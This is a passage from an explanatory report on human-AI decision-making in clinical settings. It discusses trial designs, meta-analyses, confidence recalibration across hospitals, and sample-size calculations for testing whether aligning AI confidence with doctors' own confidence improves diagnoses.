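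Their alternative randomises people instead of cases. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This "stepped double wedge" can estimate all four effects without bias, but it needs many participants. In their simulations of gradual learning, when learning added ten points, the design needed at least 260 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising single cases did. It needed about 1,250 when learning added five points. The chest X-ray experiment described earlier, which was unusually large, had 227 radiologists.

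### A learning experiment with professionals

An experiment on how alignment affects learning would have to compare two versions of a classifier that differ in how well they align with professionals' own judgment, but are equally accurate, equally persuasive and equally informative when combined with that judgment. Each professional would use only one version, since switching would mix up what they learned about each. A third group would work without AI.

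If there are too few specialists for a full double wedge, the researchers could keep these groups fixed until a final block of cases. They would then remove the AI from half of its users and give it to half of the third group for the first time. They could then estimate all four effects, but only at that point.

The doctors would need to record their confidence on every case before seeing the advice, because their confidence may change over time. They would also need to see outcomes, which are easiest to get from archived scans, provided that biopsies or long follow-up established the diagnosis regardless of what the first doctor decided. The researchers could show the outcome immediately to some doctors and weeks later to others, to test whether doctors still learn when feedback is delayed, as it is in a real clinic.

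The number of cases is a harder problem. If each doctor read 300 cases, they would see an average of 75 at each of four levels of human confidence, which might be enough to learn a rough cut-off. But they would see only seven or eight for each of the 40 pairs of confidence levels, too few to notice most reversals. The chest X-ray experiment cost about $10 per patient in radiologists' time. At that rate, 260 doctors reading 300 cases each would cost about $780,000.

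The main result would be how the gap between the two AI groups changes over the 300 cases, with each group's decisions measured against the best possible given the doctor's and the AI's confidence. If doctors with the poorly aligned version start behind but catch up, practice can make up for misalignment, and a hospital might do better to invest in feedback than in recalibration. If they stay behind despite prompt feedback, either they are following the natural rule even where it fails, or they have seen too few cases to learn the exceptions. To test which, the researchers could tell some doctors at the end which combinations are exceptions and check whether they then act on them.

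## How far results carry from one domain to another

Hospital managers considering whether better alignment would help their radiologists can draw on results from card games, paintings, chest X-rays and bail hearings. They could check whether people benefit more from AI in domains where its confidence is better aligned with their own. The 2023 comparison of four tasks did this, but other differences between the tasks explained its results at least as well as alignment did. Any comparison between domains has this problem, because domains differ in many ways.

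### Differences between domains

| Difference | Examples | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI's lead over the person | 14.0 points in Art, 2.7 in Census | A larger lead leaves more to gain from advice |
| Private information | Doctors may know a patient's history, but people judging paintings know nothing extra | People with private information can correct more of the AI's mistakes |
| Base rate of the outcome | Half of the comments in Sarcasm, about 15% of the chest X-ray findings | A low base rate makes alignment errors look smaller |
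| Costs of mistakes | A missed cancer, a lost point in a game | The same violation can be harmful in one domain and harmless in another |
| Feedback | Immediate in the card game, none in Art | People with feedback can learn when the AI misleads them |
| Reporting of confidence | A slider, four levels, a yes or no | The scale affects how much of a person's uncertainty researchers can see |

Even if people used AI advice in the same way in two domains, their accuracy could improve by different amounts. Suppose every question has two possible answers, people are right 70% of the time in both domains, and they settle each disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin. Their accuracy would then be halfway between their own and the AI's. They would gain ten percentage points in a domain where the AI is right 90% of the time, but only one point where it is right 72% of the time. If the more accurate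 AI's confidence also happened to be better aligned with people's, alignment would appear to have caused the larger gain.

The base rate can change the measured alignment error. In the misleading four-cell example, half of all nodules are malignant, and the largest violation is a fall in the probability of cancer from 80% to 40%. Suppose the doctor and the software move to a screening programme where only 2% of nodules are malignant, and both respond to malignant and benign nodules as before. By Bayes' rule, the odds of cancer in every cell shrink by a factor of 49. The 80% becomes 7.5% and the 40% becomes 1.3%, so the MAE falls from 0.40 to 0.06, although the doctor and the software are still misaligned in the same way.

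Researchers could adjust for such differences statistically if they had data from many domains, but four tasks are too few to separate alignment from six other explanations. The differences also tend to occur together, since professionals are more likely than lay participants to have private information, to face some errors that are more serious than others, and to get feedback late.

### What the meta-analyses found

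*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The meta-analysis puts the results on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation of performance, with a small correction.

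On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The effect in this second comparison was −0.27 for decisions between fixed options and 0.19 for tasks such as writing or drawing.

In the meta-analysis, results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The meta-analysis illustrates this with one experiment that used the same interface, the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI,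 which was still below the AI's 73% alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. People's tendency to overweight their own opinions could produce the same pattern, because it does little harm when those opinions are usually better.

Experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not have significantly better results than those that did not. This is not evidence against the 2023 argument, because the analysis did not consider how well the displayed confidence was aligned with people's own. Benefits in tasks where the two were well aligned could have cancelled out harm in others. The results also varied widely, and about 98% of the variation reflected something other than sampling error, so the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital.

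The original meta-analysis did not compare experiments with and without feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined its 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. Compared with the better of the person and the AI alone, the combination scored 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments had assigned feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

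*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 meta-analysis by the same team, used AI agents to find 420 papers about generative AI and extract 1,955 results from them. The pattern was similar to that in the 2024 analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The analysis excluded simple classifiers, so it has little direct bearing on nodule software. However, it found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant. This is a reason for caution in applying results from crowdworkers to doctors.

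### Seven groups of clinical results

Results differ between tasks even when all the participants are clinicians. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven sets of diagnoses that clinicians made before and after seeing an AI's answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
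| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Clinicians achieved complementarity in three tasks, the same three in which they were already better than the AI. This fits the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from the smallest dataset, with only 288 diagnoses.

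Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages clinicians from correcting its mistakes, but their counts suggest that the main problem was clinicians ignoring good advice. In those four tasks, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have. The AI was also simulated in five of the seven tasks, so its mistakes may not have resembled those of real software.

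### Two studies with several tasks

Two studies from 2026 each used similar methods across several tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of questions to more than 420 online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. Some questions were about graduate-level science, some about long stories, and others about conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. At first, participants didn't see the AI's answers, and software chose between their majority answer and the AI's based on how confident each was.

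The researchers left out one set of questions because the AI answered almost all of them correctly. On the 952 test questions from the other eight sets, participants were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The combination got four more questions right than the AI alone, three about facts that people could look up and one about science. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

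In one of the deception tasks, participants got one more question right than the AI did, but combining their answers with the AI's brought no gain. The AI's confidence was no better than chance at predicting which of its deception answers were right, so the software had no reliable basis for choosing the participants' answers over the AI's. A method that depends on the AI's confidence can therefore work in one domain and fail in another, even with the same AI.

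Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. The gain was 17 points when the AI's own answer was right and a non-significant five points when it was wrong. In the other, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed the hardest to participants. Accuracy rose from 38% to 63% for the long stories but fell from 50% to 8% for the science questions and to zero for deception. In the deception task, the AI's smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and not about whether anyone was being deceived. Each of these tasks had fewer than 20 questions, so the percentages are rough.

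*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the other study, compared ways of showing an AI's advice to students, with 20 students per display. For each of the two tasks, the researchers chose ten questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. On visual puzzles, students were most accurate when they saw the AI's probability for every option (60.5%), although the displays did not differ significantly. On logic questions from a law school admission test, students were least accurate with the probability display (47.0%) and by far the most accurate with written explanations from a language model (72.5%).

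One likely reason is that the probabilities came from different models. The neural network used for the puzzles often spread its probabilities over several options, whereas the language model used for the logic questions often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* acknowledges that the task, the model and the explanations changed together, so the results cannot show which of them mattered.

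In both studies, people benefited from the AI's right answers more than they caught its mistakes. With every display, the students corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers. This is partly expected, because correcting the AI means finding the right answer among several options, while accepting its answer takes no further work.

Neither study measured alignment. Xu and colleagues recorded both human and AI confidence, but people and the AI each rated their own answer. When they disagreed, the two ratings were about different answers, so they cannot be used directly as h and b.

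### Moving a recalibrated tool

Suppose one hospital wants to use software that another has recalibrated within each level of its doctors' confidence. The most direct evidence on whether this would work comes from the card game. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the new confidence values from one set of players and used them with another, and the MAE was still well below that of the original AI. So recalibration can carry over to new people, but both sets of players came from the same website, played the same game and reported their confidence on the same scale.

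Moving to a hospital with a different base rate would damage calibration more than alignment. If doctors and software respond to malignant and benign nodules as before, the odds of cancer change by the same factor in every cell, so the cells stay in the same order. In the screening programme, where 2% of nodules are malignant, cancer would still be most common where the recalibrated tool showed 80%, but only 7.5% of those nodules would be malignant. A doctor who took the displayed figure literally would order far too many biopsies. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions existing methods for correcting probabilities after such a change. In this simple case, the new hospital only needs to know its own base rate to make the correction.

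A different mix of cases is more dangerous. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier research by Ovadia and colleagues found that a change in the data can harm a model's calibration even when the model keeps much of its accuracy. Such a change can also harm alignment. In the four-cell example, harmless scars could explain why nodules that alarmed both the doctor and the software were often benign. If such scars are rare at the new hospital, nodules that alarm both may be benign less often there.

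| Doctor's confidence | Original software | Recalibrated software | Malignant at first hospital | Malignant at new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Low | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| High | 40% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 40% | 40% | 90% |

At the new hospital, the original software is perfectly aligned with the doctor, and the recalibration has introduced an alignment violation. Among the nodules that worry her, those shown as 40% are malignant more often than those shown as 70%. The hospital could check for this before using the tool. With 50 local cases in each of these two groups, a standard test would detect the reversal about three times in four.

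A new scale for reporting confidence also requires new bins. If doctors at one hospital choose from three confidence levels and doctors at another use a slider, the second hospital cannot divide the slider into equal thirds, because its doctors may use only the two ends of it.

A software update may require less work. If the hospital has kept its scans, outcomes and the doctors' initial confidence, it can run the new version on the old cases and recalculate the bins without new input from the doctors. This works only while the old confidence records still describe how the doctors judge cases. Experience with an AI can change how people report their confidence, as it did for the novices in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* who saw a cautious AI's probabilities.

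### Misalignment that pooling hides

Multicalibration needs thousands of cases for each level of human confidence, so a hospital would almost certainly have to pool data from many doctors. Pooling can hide a violation that affects only some of the doctors.

| | Malignant when confidence is low | Malignant when confidence is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor A** | 40% | 80% |
| **Doctor B** | 70% | 50% |
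| **Both together** | 55% | 65% |

The pooled data contain no violation, but Doctor B's own data contain one of 0.2. A tool recalibrated on the pooled data would show her a confidence of 55% for a group of nodules of which 70% are malignant, and 65% for a group of which 50% are.

Pooling can also create a violation that is absent from each doctor's own data. For example, one doctor might work in a high-risk clinic and rarely report high confidence, while another works in a low-risk clinic and often does. Each sees 100 nodules that the software puts at the same level. For the first doctor, 54 of 90 "low" nodules and 8 of 10 "high" ones are malignant. For the second, 1 of 10 "low" nodules and 27 of 90 "high" ones are. Cancer is more common at high confidence for each doctor, but in the pooled data it falls from 55% at low confidence to 35% at high.

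Researchers could reduce both problems with a statistical model that estimates each doctor's pattern separately but moves the estimate towards the group average when the doctor has few cases. They should at least report how much alignment varies between people.

### A trial in several domains

To test whether the effect of alignment carries over between domains, researchers would have to vary alignment within each one. They could recruit radiologists to judge lung nodules, dermatologists to judge skin lesions, emergency doctors to look for fractures and loan officers to assess past loans. The cases should be archived ones with known outcomes, so the loans would have to be ones the bank granted.

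In each domain, the researchers would first record professionals' unaided confidence. They would use these data to build two versions of the AI that differ only in alignment, as in the learning experiment outlined earlier, and assign the versions at random. Comparing professionals only with others doing the same task would keep differences between radiologists and loan officers from distorting the results. The researchers should use the same confidence scale and feedback rules in every domain, and decide in advance how bad each kind of mistake is.

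*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) kept every AI's accuracy at 66% but varied how well the AIs' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC. When a person and an AI worked together, their gain over whichever of them did better alone was about two percentage points larger when the AUC was 0.1 higher. The proposed trial would also need to control the relation between the AI's confidence and the person's, which is harder.

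Estimating the effect separately in four domains would show whether it is consistent across them. If it varies, four domains are too few to explain why. The researchers could therefore also randomise one likely cause of the variation, for example by giving feedback to only half of the participants in each domain.

### The number of people needed

Suppose better alignment raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, an improvement similar in size to the 0.02 from recalibration in the card game. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If all decisions were independent, the number needed in each group would be

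n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02² ≈ 6,300.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The product 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of an answer that is right 80% of the time, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. Using the slightly lower variance at 82% for the second group would reduce the number to about 6,000.

But one person's decisions are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from such differences. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 24 decisions, as in the card game, the number of decisions has to grow by a factor of

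1 + (24 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.15.

Each group would need about 13,500 decisions, or 560 people. Testing for the effect separately in four domains would take about 4,500 professionals. If researchers only wanted the average effect, and it was similar in all four domains, they could spread the 560 people per group across them. Showing that alignment helps two points more in one domain than in another would take about 1,120 people per group in each domain.

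Studies of experts are much smaller. The chest X-ray experiment had 227 radiologists, and the dermatology experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues had 37 participants. The clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed came from groups of 7, 12, 21, 21 and 274 clinicians. If each person made 24 decisions, a two-group trial with 227 people would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 4.5 points, and one with 37 people a difference of about 11. A null result from a trial of that size would be only weak evidence against an effect of two points.

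Even with 300 decisions from each person, the trial would need about 330 people per group. Collecting more decisions could not reduce this below about 310, because the groups might differ in skill by chance.

### Using both versions with each person

Researchers can remove that limit by having each person use both versions of the AI, so that differences in skill cancel out. The trial would then need about 500 people instead of 1,120 if each made 24 decisions, 12 per version, or about 40 people if each made 300. Either design requires about 12,000 readings, which would cost about $120,000 at the $10 per reading that the chest X-ray experiment paid.

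The figure of 40 holds if alignment helps everyone equally. If the effect varied between people with a standard deviation of five points, the trial would need about 90 doctors. The researchers would also need many cases, and should show each case with one version to half of the doctors and with the other to the rest. Otherwise a few unusual nodules could determine the result.

The greatest risk is that experience with one version affects how people use the other. A doctor who has learned to distrust a poorly aligned AI may keep distrusting its replacement. Li and colleagues also observed a drift in people's own confidence that persisted after the AI was removed. Switching versions from case to case would be worse, because doctors would in effect be using a single AI with mixed alignment.

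A better design would give each doctor one long block of cases per version, in random order, with a block of unaided cases in between to show whether the doctor's confidence has returned to its earlier level. The researchers could also compare the versions using only the first block, before any carry-over is possible, but with 20 doctors per version and 150 cases each, they could reliably detect only a difference of at least about eight points. A within-person trial is therefore a practical way to measure the effect on doctors who already know both versions, but measuring how alignment affects learning requires separate groups.
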